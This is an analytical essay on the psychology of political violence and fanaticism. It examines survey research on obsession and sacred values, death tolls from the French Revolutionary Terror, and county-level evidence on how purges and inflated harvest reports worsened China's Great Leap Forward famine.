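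Bélanger, Snook and colleagues induced an obsessive mindset in some of 315 environmentalists. These participants expressed more support for political violence than a control group and identified more with villains in a set of pictures that paired heroes, villains, victims and people receiving help. In another experiment, the researchers asked some of 179 Black Lives Matter supporters to adopt a villain's role, which also increased support for violence.

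This is surprising, since extremists usually present themselves as heroes. The researchers think that obsessive people redefine the villain as someone who does what justice requires. In another of their studies, environmentalists who identified with villains did tend to see villains as justified and heroes as harmful. The result from inducing an obsessive mindset is more important, because it gives some reason to think that obsession can cause support for violence, not only accompany it. However, the participants were Americans who had held that mindset for only a few minutes, and they expressed their support in a questionnaire.

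### From intention to action

Fewer than 1% of people with radical beliefs ever commit political violence, according to the estimate that Wolfowicz and colleagues use. Such a low rate makes it very hard to identify those who will. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 radicals will attack someone, and that a questionnaire correctly identifies 90 of them while wrongly flagging only one in ten of the others. It will flag 1,080 people, 990 of whom would never attack anyone. No known questionnaire is nearly that accurate. There is also less evidence about behaviour than about attitudes. Wolfowicz and colleagues could examine 101 factors for radical attitudes but only 33 for behaviour.

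To get closer to actual violence, Bélanger and colleagues gave a version of their survey to 80 male jihadists in Spanish prisons. Moral neutralization and obsessive passion were again clearly linked to violent intentions. The link with perceived discrimination was weaker, and its confidence interval just included zero. A method that shrinks unhelpful coefficients towards zero gave the same result, with coefficients of 0.59 for obsessive passion, 0.58 for moral neutralization and 0.02 for discrimination. Past activism had a negative coefficient (−0.27), but the sample is too small to conclude much from that.

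Nobody followed the prisoners over time, so the data cannot show that grievance draws people in and then stops mattering. The researchers used just two questions to ask what the men were willing to do now, and few admitted to strongly violent intentions, which prisoners have obvious reasons to hide. Because every man in the sample was an offender, the study compares more willing prisoners with less willing ones and does not explain what had separated them from equally angry men who did not offend.

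The main survey has a different limitation because it covers supporters of governing parties and members of majority religions. These people seldom have the most to complain about, so discrimination might matter more among minorities. The survey also asked its questions only once, so it cannot show which attitude came first.

### Offering money for a sacred value

In *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) asked Palestinians and Israelis to consider compromises over issues they held sacred, and varied the terms. Adding a material incentive to a compromise increased violent opposition to it. Opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic compromise over one of its own sacred values.

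Ordinary bargaining does not easily explain the effect of money. Suppose a man values his claim to some land at 10 points and peace at 4, so he rejects a deal that would leave him 6 points worse off. Adding a payment worth 3 points should halve his loss. He might still refuse, but he should have less reason to be angry. People instead become more hostile, which suggests that the payment changes what the deal means to them, turning a painful concession into a sale. This fits Katsafanas's definition of a sacred value, under which even contemplating the exchange is wrong. A more mundane explanation is that the offer looks like a trick, or shows that the other side could be made to pay more.

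The effect of symbolic concessions is just as important, because it shows that these people were not completely rigid. They became less opposed to giving up something sacred when their adversaries gave up something sacred too, even though the concession brought them no material benefit. A sacred value can therefore rule out trades for material gain but still allow trades for symbolic concessions. An agent that only maximized its share of the land would value such a concession only if it made getting the land more likely.

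Atran later wrote, in an excerpt published by the Library of Social Science (2018), that offers of money, or of a life free from political violence, can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. The research again measured what people said they would do. *What Sustains Wars*, a 2025 review that draws on behavioural and brain studies of committed fighters, warns that attempts to buy off extremists could backfire for the same reason. It also acknowledges that groups do a good deal of calculating when they compete for power and resources, so devotion to a sacred value does not end calculation altogether.

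People have sometimes killed to prevent a compromise. Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, accused him of renouncing eternal Jewish rights to the land. But many other Israelis opposed the same compromise, some of them furiously, without killing anyone.

### A survey about eternal punishment

A few researchers have asked people what they would do to their enemies if nothing prevented them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), by David Althaus and co-authors, reports a survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, of whom 1,084 passed the quality checks and were included in the results. The survey asked whether, if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The researchers counted the people who agreed, who also chose "forever" when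 asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and who thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved such a fate. Between 11% and 14% of respondents met all three conditions in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19% and 25% did in China, Turkey and Saudi Arabia.

Combining the questions greatly reduced the percentages. In Pakistan, 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions. Many people had evidently agreed with a statement without accepting its implications in other questions. Only 13% of the Pakistani respondents had passed the quality checks. Differences between countries are especially doubtful because the researchers recruited British and most American respondents through one company and respondents in the other countries through another.

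Althaus and his co-authors suspect that some respondents used the question to express disapproval of evil people, and were answering quickly to earn more per hour. Agreement did correlate with signs of fanaticism, such as wanting society to enforce one's own core beliefs whether or not other people agree (r = 0.37). But the correlations were modest, and approving of an imaginary hell had no consequences for respondents. The survey is better evidence that many people find limitless punishment acceptable in the abstract than that they would help to carry it out.

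### Who caused the deaths since 1800?

Historical records show violence that people actually committed, but they don't include survey data on what those people believed. Althaus and his co-authors looked at events since 1800 in which mass violence killed more than 500,000 people. These events caused 253 million deaths in total. They attribute 174 million of these deaths (69%) to fanatical actors and 40 million (16%) to non-fanatical ones, and place the remaining 39 million or so in neither group. They also judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities. The exceptions are the First World War, which they attribute mainly to rivalry between states, and King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed.

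They left out famines they considered accidental. This removed about 30 million deaths in China's Great Leap Forward, which they blame on delusional theories of farming, and another 25 to 30 million in British India, where colonial rule and a belief in free markets made the effects of droughts worse. They kept the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because they judged that Stalin deliberately made it worse. For some nineteenth-century events they also kept deaths from disease and hunger, because the records rarely separate them from killings.

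Leaving out the famines changes the percentage less than one might expect. The share is about 66% if the Chinese deaths count as fanatical and the Indian ones as non-fanatical, 56% if neither famine counts as fanatical, and about 75% if both do.

The exclusion matters more when the tally is used to study single-mindedness. Althaus and his co-authors wanted to know what people ultimately value, so they counted only deaths that someone intended. But a government can also kill millions by pursuing one goal and disregarding what it destroys. Researchers studying motivational imbalance would want to include those deaths.

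The essay's definition of fanaticism is a bigger problem. It identifies fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and willingness to use any means, including violence. If a regime counts as fanatical partly because it is willing to use violence, it is not very surprising that fanatical regimes committed most of the violence. The tally also includes only atrocities, so it omits dogmatic movements that killed few people and doesn't show how often fanatical governments commit mass murder compared with other governments.

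Readers have disputed particular cases. In the forum comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an Indonesian sociologist pointed to the killing of between 500,000 and 1 million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged while presenting liberal democracy as a universal ideal. A co-author replied that fanatical anti-communism was largely to blame and that liberal states had betrayed their own principles. Another reader objected that Marxists say the same about communist crimes. The deaths in Indonesia are too few to change the overall percentage much, but the exchange shows how heavily the classification of a case depends on the coder's judgement of which ideas were responsible.

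Even with perfect coding, the 69% would be the share of deaths in which fanatics were involved, and some of those people would have died anyway. In a LessWrong discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one co-author suggests that without fanaticism, eight of the ten worst atrocities might not have happened or might have been less severe. That may be right, especially for the Holocaust, but a tally cannot test what would have happened without fanaticism. *Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021) offers a partial alternative. It treats the conquest of territory as the basic motive for atrocities between 1800 and 2020, and hostility between groups as adding to that motive. In its data, religion, ethnicity and political ideology are each associated with mass atrocities, and religion more strongly than ethnicity.

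A count by regime is also weak evidence about the people who did the killing. Althaus and his co-authors acknowledge that fanatical movements contain conformists and opportunists as well as true believers. They describe how a member of the Nazi party might have started with mild prejudices, repeated harsher ones because his career or safety depended on it, and gradually come to believe them. He might have scored low on obsessive passion when he joined, and his later answers would have been unreliable because the wrong ones could have got him killed.

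## The Jacobin Terror in trial records and historians' explanations

Fear also makes it hard to know what people believed in revolutionary France. Many deputies voted for the repressive laws of 1793–94 and later said they had never wanted them. But the courts recorded whom they condemned, where, when and for what, so historians can test their explanations of this repression, usually called the Terror, against those records as well as speeches.

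The leaders of the Terror had begun as legal reformers. They proclaimed the rights of man in 1789 and gave France a milder penal code in 1791. That year Maximilien Robespierre, a provincial lawyer who became the best-known member of the radical Jacobin Club, asked the assembly to abolish the death penalty. In July 1792 he was still repeating Montesquieu's view that terror is the principle of despotism (Biard 2019, *Réflexions autour de « la Terreur »*).

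### War, revolt and the first purge

In January 1793 the National Convention, the elected assembly of the new republic, had Louis XVI executed. By spring France was fighting most of Europe. Its army lost at Neerwinden, the defeated commander went over to the Austrians, and a revolt against conscription spread through the Vendée, in the west. Within a month the Convention sent deputies into the provinces with emergency powers, created a Revolutionary Tribunal in Paris for political crimes, and set up local surveillance committees and the Committee of Public Safety, which soon became the real government. A decree of 19 March outlawed rebels and allowed military commissions to have those caught with weapons executed within 24 hours.

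The Girondins, a loose group around the journalist Jacques-Pierre Brissot, were the first deputies to fall. On 2 June the Convention, surrounded by armed Parisians, removed 29 of them. According to Biard, nobody yet meant to kill them. One gendarme guarded each of them at home, and two-thirds escaped within three weeks. Their flight made them look guilty, especially after Charlotte Corday, whom the authorities linked to the fugitives, murdered the radical deputy Jean-Paul Marat on 13 July. By then Lyon and other cities were rebelling against the Convention in the "Federalist" revolts. In October the Convention ordered the arrest or trial of more than 120 deputies, and the Tribunal sent Brissot and 20 colleagues to the guillotine.

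On 17 September the Convention had also passed the Law of Suspects. Liberty, Equality, Fraternity's online translation, *The Law of Suspects*, shows that officials had to arrest anyone whose "conduct, associations, comments, or writings" favoured tyranny or federalism. They also had to arrest nobles and relatives of émigrés who had "not constantly demonstrated their devotion to the Revolution". Even the radical priest Jacques Roux, who thought the law wise, warned that a strict reading would endanger a huge number of people. Biard finds that in practice the surveillance committees protected their neighbours more often than they pursued them.

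### Robespierre on virtue and terror

On 5 February 1794 Robespierre told the Convention why the republic needed terror. His speech, *On the Moral and Political Principles of Domestic Policy*, starts from Montesquieu's idea that every form of government has a "spring" that drives it. The spring of a republic is virtue, meaning love of country and its laws, and a readiness to put the public interest before one's own. Robespierre argued that virtue is enough in peacetime, but that during a revolution people without virtue are trying to destroy the republic, and reason will not stop them. He concluded that the government must combine "virtue, without which terror is fatal; terror, without which virtue is powerless". He added that terror is only justice that is prompt, severe and inflexible, so a republic that uses it is applying its principles.

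If virtue means putting the public interest first, and the government knows what that interest is, then someone who opposes the government has a moral defect as well as a different opinion. Robespierre drew this conclusion when he called whatever corrupts "counter-revolutionary". He also said the republic had much less to fear from too much energy than from too much weakness, which made sparing the guilty a worse mistake than punishing too harshly. He compared people who pleaded for mercy to men who throw themselves between the enemy and French bayonets.

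Moderates could hardly clear themselves of suspicion. Robespierre described two factions, one urging weakness and the other excess, and accused both of working for France's enemies, so a false patriot could look either mild or zealous. Good news didn't show that the danger had passed, because he held that frightened conspirators had merely hidden themselves better. Katsafanas's fanatics protect a value from argument in much the same way, although Robespierre was protecting a belief about enemies. In *On the Principles of Political Morality*, published in translation in Philadelphia in 1794, he still threatens death to anyone who turns terror against peaceable citizens or treats honest errors as crimes, but the government would decide which errors were honest.

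The executions had already peaked before the speech, so it cannot have caused most of them, but it helped prepare for the next trials. By early April the Tribunal had condemned the Hébertists, allies of the journalist Jacques Hébert who wanted harsher measures, and the Dantonists, who had called for clemency. One of the Dantonists was Robespierre's old schoolfriend Camille Desmoulins. Robespierre had been a witness at his wedding.

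Linton (2014), replying to reviewers of her book *Choosing Terror*, describes how politicians managed these trials by starting the cases, writing the stories that cast the accused as conspirators, appearing as witnesses and pressuring court officials. Almost every leading politician who came before the Tribunal in this period was condemned. Other defendants had much better odds, as the Tribunal acquitted 2,357 people and sentenced 2,639 to death between 1793 and 1795.

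### Greer's count

In *The Incidence of the Terror During the French Revolution* (1935), the American historian Donald Greer counted 16,594 death sentences passed by courts and commissions across France. *Contabilità numerica delle vittime e recenti definizioni del Terrore*, an Italian collection of extracts from historians, gives his figures alongside later estimates.

Nearly 7,000 of the death sentences, about two-fifths, came in December 1793 and January 1794. Paris accounted for 2,625, and most of the others came from areas touched by the Vendée or Federalist revolts. Six departments had no executions, and well over a third had fewer than ten. About 72% of the condemned were charged with sedition and another 21% with other political offenses, such as treason, federalism or seditious opinions. Greer found that the March decree against rebels led to more executions than all the other laws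 combined. Peasants and workers made up 59% of the dead. Nobles made up about 8%, several times their share of the population.

Greer estimated a total of 35,000 to 40,000 deaths after adding 10,000 to 12,000 executions without trial and the deaths in prison. Timothy Tackett, a historian of the revolution, thinks the total was probably at least 40,000 and that 300,000 or more suspects were arrested. These totals largely leave out the Vendée, where recent research suggests that about 170,000 inhabitants and some 30,000 republican soldiers died in battle, in massacres and from other effects of the war. Brown (2020), reviewing a book by Biard and Linton, cites 11,000 people killed in three months by General Turreau's columns, which the republic sent to devastate the region. If all the Vendée deaths are included, the courts were responsible for only about 7% of the total. Much of the argument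 over what caused the Terror is therefore also about which deaths to count as part of it.

### What the Law of 22 Prairial changed

Late in the Terror, on 10 June 1794 (22 Prairial in the revolutionary calendar), Robespierre's ally Georges Couthon persuaded the Convention to pass the period's most notorious law, which simplified the Paris Tribunal's procedure. The text, in Liberty, Equality, Fraternity's *The Law of 22 Prairial Year II (10 June 1794)*, made death the only penalty. Jurors could convict without witnesses if they had "moral" proof, meaning whatever would convince a reasonable mind. The enemies of the people now included anyone who had spread false news, corrupted morals or tried "to inspire discouragement". The socialist historian Jaurès, in *Socialist History of the French Revolution*, remarked that crimes so vague threatened every man in France, revolutionary or not.

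The law also abolished defence counsel. Under its terms, patriotic jurors would protect wrongly accused patriots, while conspirators would have no defender. But the trial was supposed to determine whether the accused was a patriot or a conspirator. When a deputy asked in the Convention what the clause meant, someone objected that constant requests for explanation weakened the most beneficial laws.

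The Tribunal had passed 1,251 death sentences in its first 14 months. It passed 1,376 in the six weeks or so after the law, about ten times the earlier rate. This comparison exaggerates the law's effect, because the pace had already risen sharply by June. De Mari (1997), in *Notes sur la loi du 22 prairial an II*, reports a fairer one by the historian Albert Mathiez:

| Paris Tribunal | Death sentences | Acquittals | Death sentences as share of both |
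|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days before the law | 577 | 182 | 76% |
| 23 Prairial to 8 Thermidor (46 days) | 1,285 | 278 | 82% |

Death sentences a little more than doubled, mainly because the Tribunal tried twice as many people. If it had kept condemning 76% of them, it would still have sent almost 1,190 to the guillotine. Harsher verdicts therefore explain only about 100 of the 700 extra deaths.

The law probably helped the court to work faster, but the number of trials was growing anyway. The Tribunal gave 218 judgments in the month of Germinal (March–April) and 525 in the next. In April and May the government also moved most political trials from the provinces to Paris. De Mari's approximate figures show the effect:

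| Period | Tried in Paris | Sentenced to death | Tried elsewhere | Sentenced to death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–September 1793 | 286 | 24% | 3,000 | 33% |
| October 1793–mid-March 1794 | 921 | 43% | 17,000 | 60% |
| Late March–July 1794 | 2,854 | 75% | 1,500 | 66% |

These percentages imply about 10,600 death sentences nationwide in the second period and 3,100 in the third. Judicial killing was therefore falling in France as a whole during the summer of 1794, even as the killing in Paris made the city infamous. De Mari concludes that the law did not begin a new phase of the Terror in terms of numbers. Much of the law codified what provincial judges were already doing and brought it under central control.

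He sees a greater change in how the government justified itself. Couthon told the deputies that the aim was less to punish the republic's enemies than to annihilate them. He did not cite an emergency, and an exceptional measure was becoming a normal one. Historians disagree about the motive. Biard lists several possibilities, including panic after an attempt to assassinate a member of the Committee, a long-planned centralization, and even a wish to end the repression by sorting the suspects one last time. The last is hard to reconcile with a law whose only penalty was death.

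### Civil war, ideology or fear?

The oldest explanation is that the revolutionaries were responding to an emergency. Greer's figures support it well, since the executions were concentrated in areas of revolt and about three-quarters of the condemned had taken up arms against the republic. François Furet, the best-known critic of this view, objected that the Terror reached its height after the military recovery. Biard replies that the war in the Pyrenees began to turn only in early 1794, and that people who remembered the defeats of 1793 could not know that the victories would continue. A simpler explanation for the winter peak is that governments capture most rebels when they defeat them, so mass executions tend to follow victory.

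The emergency does not explain the Terror in Paris in June and July 1794, when the main revolts were over and French armies were winning. Even in an emergency, officials could choose how harshly to act. Tackett found that the severity of repression depended partly on local feuds and on which deputy the Convention had sent, and some deputies were far less aggressive than others.

Furet traced the Terror to an idea, Rousseau's concept of the general will, as Decriem explains in reading notes on Biard and Linton's book. In this view, if the people have a single true will, an organized opposition can only be a conspiracy against them. Dan Edelstein instead emphasizes natural right, the belief in laws that bind everyone before any government exists. In *The Terror of Natural Right* (2009), he argues that revolutionaries came to see people who broke these laws as enemies of humanity, outside the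 protection of ordinary justice. The decree outlawing rebels fits this argument, and so does Robespierre's claim in February 1794 that society owes protection only to peaceable citizens.

These theories do not explain the timing well. The ideas were available in 1789, but Biard notes that between then and 1791 the courts executed only one man for the new crime of offending against the nation. Robespierre went from opposing the death penalty to defending terror within three years, while his admiration for Rousseau stayed the same. Ideology helps explain whom the leaders counted as enemies once they felt in danger and why clemency came to look like treason, but it explains much less well why the killing began in 1793 and was concentrated in the west.

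Tackett and Linton put more weight on emotion. According to its publisher's summary, Tackett's *The coming of the terror in the French Revolution* argues that the violence grew out of a cycle of rumour, denunciation and panic, and was neither planned in advance nor required by an ideology. The panic had some basis, since two leading generals had defected and assassins had killed two deputies. Linton adds that the deputies were also a danger to one another. In April 1793 they gave up their immunity from arrest, so a colleague's accusation could now lead to their execution. They could not admit to being afraid, because innocent people were supposed to be fearless. It was also risky to let an accused rival go free. Marat was tried and acquitted that same month, and he returned to the Convention as a dangerous enemy of his accusers.

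This account fits the rigged faction trials better than either of the others. Linton says that some accusers sincerely believed their rivals were corrupt or in foreign pay, but that fear made them pitiless. The account also helps explain how the laws passed. Most deputies belonged to neither the Jacobin Club nor its allies in the Convention. In early 1793 many of them agreed that harsh laws were necessary, but by the time of the Prairial law few dared to speak against a measure they thought might be used on them. Deputies who kept quiet usually survived. An assembly can therefore act fanatically even if most of its members are not fanatics, provided that the moderates are more afraid of objecting than of going along. But the evidence for their fear is flawed, because surviving deputies had good reason to claim afterwards that they had voted under duress.

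Fear among politicians directly explains few of the deaths in Greer's count, because most of the victims were far from Paris and had never sat in the Convention. Linton accepts this and treats the "politicians' terror" as a distinct process. Civil war best explains how many people died and where. But the war might have ended in far fewer executions if the men directing it could have argued for mercy without risking their own lives.

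### 9 Thermidor and the "system of terror"

On 26 July 1794 Robespierre told the Convention that there was a new conspiracy among its members, but he did not name all the conspirators. Any deputy who had quarrelled with him could imagine being one of them. The next day, 9 Thermidor, the deputies shouted him down and voted for his arrest. The Tribunal only confirmed his identity before he was guillotined, and more than 100 people died with him over three days, according to Linton.

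A month later Jean-Lambert Tallien, one of the deputies who had brought Robespierre down, told the Convention that France had lived under a "system of terror" devised by Robespierre, and that the Convention had been its victim and never its accomplice. This account suited both the Convention, which had voted for every one of the repressive laws, and Tallien, who had carried out a mission of his own in the provinces. Biard reports that Robespierre had used the phrase "system of terror" four times that summer, but to describe a campaign of fear and slander that he thought his enemies were waging against the government.

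Biard and Linton therefore doubt that there ever was such a system. The Convention never decreed that terror was "the order of the day", although demonstrators demanded this on 5 September 1793. It adopted repressive measures piecemeal alongside price controls, social policies and mass mobilization, and kept much of the emergency government after Robespierre's death. Biard and Linton do not excuse the violence, and write that the revolutionaries lost the revolution's moral gains by using terror to defend them. This makes terror a clear case of what psychologists call a counterfinal means.

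Brown finds their case against the label strong, but objects that they make the Tribunal look too regular by leaving out its worst abuses. These included the batch trials that emptied the Paris prisons in June and July 1794, and the execution in a single day of 28 tax contractors, among them the chemist Antoine Lavoisier. The dispute is also about which evidence to trust. After Thermidor, people sent large numbers of denunciations to Paris, one of which claimed that a deputy on mission had called for two million more heads. Such letters helped create the image of a bloodthirsty system, but their writers often wanted revenge or had a past to hide.

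## The Great Leap Forward in county and provincial data

Historians of the Terror can rarely measure how much fear changed what politicians did. Researchers have come closer with China's Great Leap Forward, the campaign that Mao Zedong, leader of the Chinese Communist Party, launched in 1958 to raise farm and factory output rapidly. It led to a famine that killed about 30 million people between 1959 and 1961, mostly in the countryside. Estimates of the toll range from 16.5 million, the lower figure in Kasahara and Li's *Grain Exports and the Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (2017), to 45 million, the upper figure in Rothschild's *State Repression and Selective Expression* (2025). Some of China's roughly 2,000 counties lost far more people than others. The party had also purged some counties more heavily than others just beforehand, so researchers can check whether the purge made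 the famine worse.

### From the purge to the famine

In 1957 Mao invited the public to criticize the party. Many educated people complained about repression, the lack of democracy and the haste of socialist reform, and in June he turned on them. By the end of 1958, the Anti-Rightist Campaign had branded nearly half a million people as "rightists", and the authorities had taken their jobs and sent them to labour camps and collective farms. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) reports that officials made up 60% of the victims on average in the 83 counties whose official histories give the numbers. Criticizing the state's compulsory grain purchases was one of the main grounds for the label. The officials who kept their posts had therefore seen colleagues punished for questioning a policy they now had to carry out.

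Mao put similar pressure on senior officials. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how he attacked Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who were in charge of economic planning, for "rightist conservatism" until both confessed their mistakes. The cautious leader of Henan province lost his post, while Ke Qingshi, an enthusiast for the Leap, was promoted to the Politburo.

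In the summer of 1958, local officials began competing to announce record harvests. On 8 June a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield equivalent to 15 tonnes per hectare. By late September the highest claim was 64 tonnes, in the western province of Qinghai. Claims for rice rose from 24 tonnes in July to 451 in September, or 45 kilograms from every square metre. The party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, celebrated such claims in hundreds of articles. Nationally, the reported grain harvest was 88% too high in 1958 and 59% too high in 1959. Shandong reported about four times its real harvest in 1958, while Jilin, which exaggerated least of the 22 provinces with figures, overstated its harvest by 13%.

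The leaders in Beijing knew the figures were inflated but badly underestimated by how much. In November 1958 the vice-premier for agriculture, Tan Zhenlin, allowed for exaggeration and still estimated the year's harvest at 425 million tonnes, guaranteeing at least 375 million. The true figure was about 200 million. Mao worried about what to do with the surplus and proposed planting less, and by 1959 the area sown with grain was 13% smaller than in 1957. About 41 million people had also left farming for steelmaking and other industry, and those who stayed had less reason to work hard because the new communes fed everyone regardless of effort. Between 1957 and 1959 the harvest fell by 13%, while the state took 40% more grain.

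The delusional farming theories that Althaus and his co-authors blame for the famine did help shrink the harvest, but the state also forcibly took far more of what remained.

### How a false report became a lethal quota

Officials had to deliver between 80% and 90% of any surplus, meaning the grain left after a community had met its needs. Suppose a village of 1,000 people harvests 260 tonnes and may keep 220 tonnes for food, seed and animals, and the state takes 85% of the rest. The village leader can report the true harvest or claim 400 tonnes, an exaggeration of 54%.

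| | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Real harvest | 260 tonnes | 260 tonnes |
| Reported harvest | 260 tonnes | 400 tonnes |
| Surplus on paper | 40 tonnes | 180 tonnes |
| State's share (85%) | 34 tonnes | 153 tonnes |
| Grain left in the village | 226 tonnes | 107 tonnes |
| Grain left per person | 226 kg | 107 kg |

The minimum ration for city adults who did little physical work was 165 kilograms a year, barely enough to prevent hunger. The false report leaves the villagers far below that, even if they eat their seed grain. They lose 850 kilograms of grain for every tonne reported but not harvested, and overstating the harvest by only 28% is enough to put them below the minimum.

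Real quotas were usually less extreme than the one in this example. The state took nearly two-fifths of the national crop in 1959, not three-fifths. But real officials did face the leader's predicament. Once he had claimed 400 tonnes, he could explain a shortfall only by admitting that he had lied or by accusing the farmers of hiding grain. Many officials accused the farmers. They ransacked homes, interrogated heads of households and withheld rations from people who had no grain left to hand over.

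The central government helped create the competition among local officials. Starting in 1958, it assigned most counties a grain yield target based on their location, and every target was unrealistic. Liu and Zhou (2017), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, compared counties on either side of the boundaries between target zones. They estimate that a target one standard deviation higher led to 18 more deaths per thousand people in 1960. That is a very large effect, since the official national death rate that year was about 25 per thousand.

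### Did the purge make officials more extreme?

He and Wu searched county histories for the number of people purged as rightists and found it for 1,389 counties, where the average was 180. They then recorded death rates and over-extraction, which they define as the state leaving people with less than 165 kilograms of grain each in a given year.

Heavily purged counties might always have had higher death rates, so He and Wu used a method called difference-in-differences. They compared each county in 1958–1961 with the same county in 1954–1957, and checked whether death rates had risen more where the purge had been heavier. This removes the effects of permanent differences between counties and of any shock that affected the whole country equally. The method works only if death rates would have followed similar paths across counties without the purge, and they had followed similar paths before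 it.

A quarter of the counties had 55 purge victims or fewer, and a quarter had 226 or more. An increase from 55 to 226 victims raised the probability of over-extraction, which averaged about one-half, by 0.11. It also raised mortality in a famine year by about 8%, from 26 to 28 deaths per thousand people. In normal years 10 to 13 people per thousand died, so the heavier purge increased the number of famine deaths by roughly a seventh.

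This may seem small beside the scale of the famine because the method detects only differences between counties. Officials in a county with few victims read the same newspapers and knew what happened to rightists elsewhere. If the purge frightened everyone, the calculation would remove most of its effect along with the rest of the national shock.

The purge might also have been heaviest in counties that were going to suffer more anyway. To address this, He and Wu used the military border from the civil war of 1946–1949. The Communists had controlled the counties north of it during the war and had already purged many opponents there, while the southern counties came under their rule later. The front had shifted back and forth, so neighbouring counties on either side should have been otherwise much alike. He and Wu used a regression discontinuity design to test for a sudden jump at the border.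 Counties just south of it had almost twice as many purge victims in 1957–58 as those just north, and their death rate in 1960 was about 22% higher. These southern counties had kept more of their grain than their northern neighbours before the purge, but soon kept less.

These estimates imply that doubling the number of victims raised the death rate in 1960 by about 38%. The equivalent figure in the main comparison is about 4%. Part of the gap may arise because 1960 was the worst year, but the border comparison could also reflect differences other than the purge. More of the southern officials, He and Wu suggest, had served the defeated Nationalist government. Such officials had a reason to prove their loyalty regardless of how many of their neighbours the party had purged. The border comparison is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

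He and Wu also ran falsification tests, which check whether a method finds effects where there should be none. If heavy purges were only a sign that a county was brutal or badly run, earlier repression should also predict the famine. Neither the 1950–1953 campaign against "counterrevolutionaries" nor the anti-corruption drives of 1951–52 was related to over-extraction or deaths. Those campaigns had not punished anyone for doubting the grain policy, which the state introduced only later. The main result also held in counties that changed their party secretary after the purge, so it does not depend on the same zealot having run both the purge and the Great Leap.

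The evidence that fear made officials lie is weaker. He and Wu collected 1,888 record yields that the *People's Daily* had reported from 865 counties. Heavily purged counties were more likely to appear, but the chance of appearing in a given year was only about two percentage points higher for a county with 226 victims than for one with 55. The result was statistically significant at the usual level when they measured victims per thousand people, but not when they used the number of victims. Most exaggerations never reached a national newspaper, so these reports are a crude measure of lying.

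A purge can also change policy by replacing doubters with believers. He and Wu think this mattered less, because the victims made up less than 8% of party membership in an average county and officials often chose them just to fill a quota. Heavier purges did not lead to more turnover among county secretaries either. But He and Wu could not separate the two effects, and their personnel data do not cover the lower officials who replaced the victims.

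### How much of the famine came from procurement?

Kasahara and Li estimated how many of the excess deaths in 1960 would have been avoided if one condition in 1959 had been the same as in 1957:

| Condition restored to its 1957 state | Fall in excess deaths in 1960 |
|---|---|
| Share of the harvest that the state took | 61% |
| Size of the harvest | 45% |
| Rule for setting quotas | 27% |
| Grain exports | 15% |
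| Weather | 10% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because the causes overlap. Death rates climb steeply as food runs out, so removing any one of several causes would have saved many of the same people. The rule for setting quotas also helps determine the state's share. During the Leap, the rule became harsher on productive counties and less responsive to bad harvests. Weather, which the Chinese government still blames for the famine, made the smallest difference.

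Kasahara and Li find that exports did more harm in counties far from a railway or with few party members. They think this is because provincial governments could not easily confirm that people there were short of food. Remoteness could also protect people. Gooch (2018) shows in *Resistance is Futile* that in provinces whose leaders sided with Mao, fewer people died where the land was rugged. She estimates that in Sichuan, Henan and Anhui, the three most notorious of these provinces, a one-standard-deviation increase in ruggedness would have cut the excess death rate from 8.2% to 4.7%.

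Gooch concludes that communities avoided carrying out the Leap when they could get away with it. If so, many local leaders complied only because someone was watching. But grain is also harder to haul out of the hills. In an Anhui county she cites, communes beside a navigable river lost more grain than those farther from the water, which may have had nothing to do with anyone's opinions.

### The dispute about ambition

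The best-known argument that career ambition, as well as fear, drove the radicalism is *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011). Kung and Chen compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, who ranked just below. Alternates stood to gain much more status and privilege from another promotion, while full members had little chance of reaching the Politburo. Kung and Chen reported that under alternates, excess procurement was about 3% higher and the excess death rate was higher by 1.11 per thousand. They also reported that rank alone explained 16.83% of the excess death rate.

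These figures did not hold up in a critical re-examination that Yang, Xu and Tao published in 2014. According to Gooch's summary, they found that provinces took more grain and had more people eating in communal mess halls if their first secretaries had received a special promotion in 1956 or 1959 instead of rising through the ranks. The leaders of Sichuan, Henan and Anhui had all been promoted this way. Ambition could still explain this pattern, since a man who had risen by favour might hope to rise again. Gratitude could explain it equally well, or Mao might have promoted men who already agreed with him.

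Kung (2014) replied with a new analysis, *The Emperor Strikes Back*. He compared leaders ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership, and found a gap in procurement three times as large as the average gap between full and alternate members. He also suggested that Mao had promoted a few radical but low-ranking full members shortly before the Leap to show the others that zeal could still earn promotion. However, China had fewer than 30 provinces, so only a handful of leaders can have been close to the line.

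In 2023 the *American Political Science Review* issued an Expression of Concern about *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, which it had originally published. The notice cites possible errors in how Kung and Chen compiled their indicators and described their models, serious enough to "make the core findings unreliable". The original data are no longer available, so nobody can recalculate the results. An expression of concern is milder than a retraction, but the 2011 figures should no longer count as evidence. Ambition plausibly still mattered, given how openly Mao rewarded enthusiasts, but how much it mattered and whether rank is the right way to measure it are open questions.

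### What officials knew

Fan and colleagues inferred what provincial leaders knew about the famine from how they distributed grain. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, but provincial officials decided how much of the grain the state bought to sell back to hungry villages, and from 1958 they no longer had to report that amount. In 1959, and possibly earlier, they already sold back more where the famine was worse. Beijing's transfers did not favour the starving provinces until 1961. Provincial officials therefore quietly used accurate information about the famine while reporting false figures to Beijing.

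Xue Muqiao, who had run the national statistics bureau, similarly told his provincial colleagues to report whatever pleased their provincial leaders but to keep the real figures in case the central government asked for them later.

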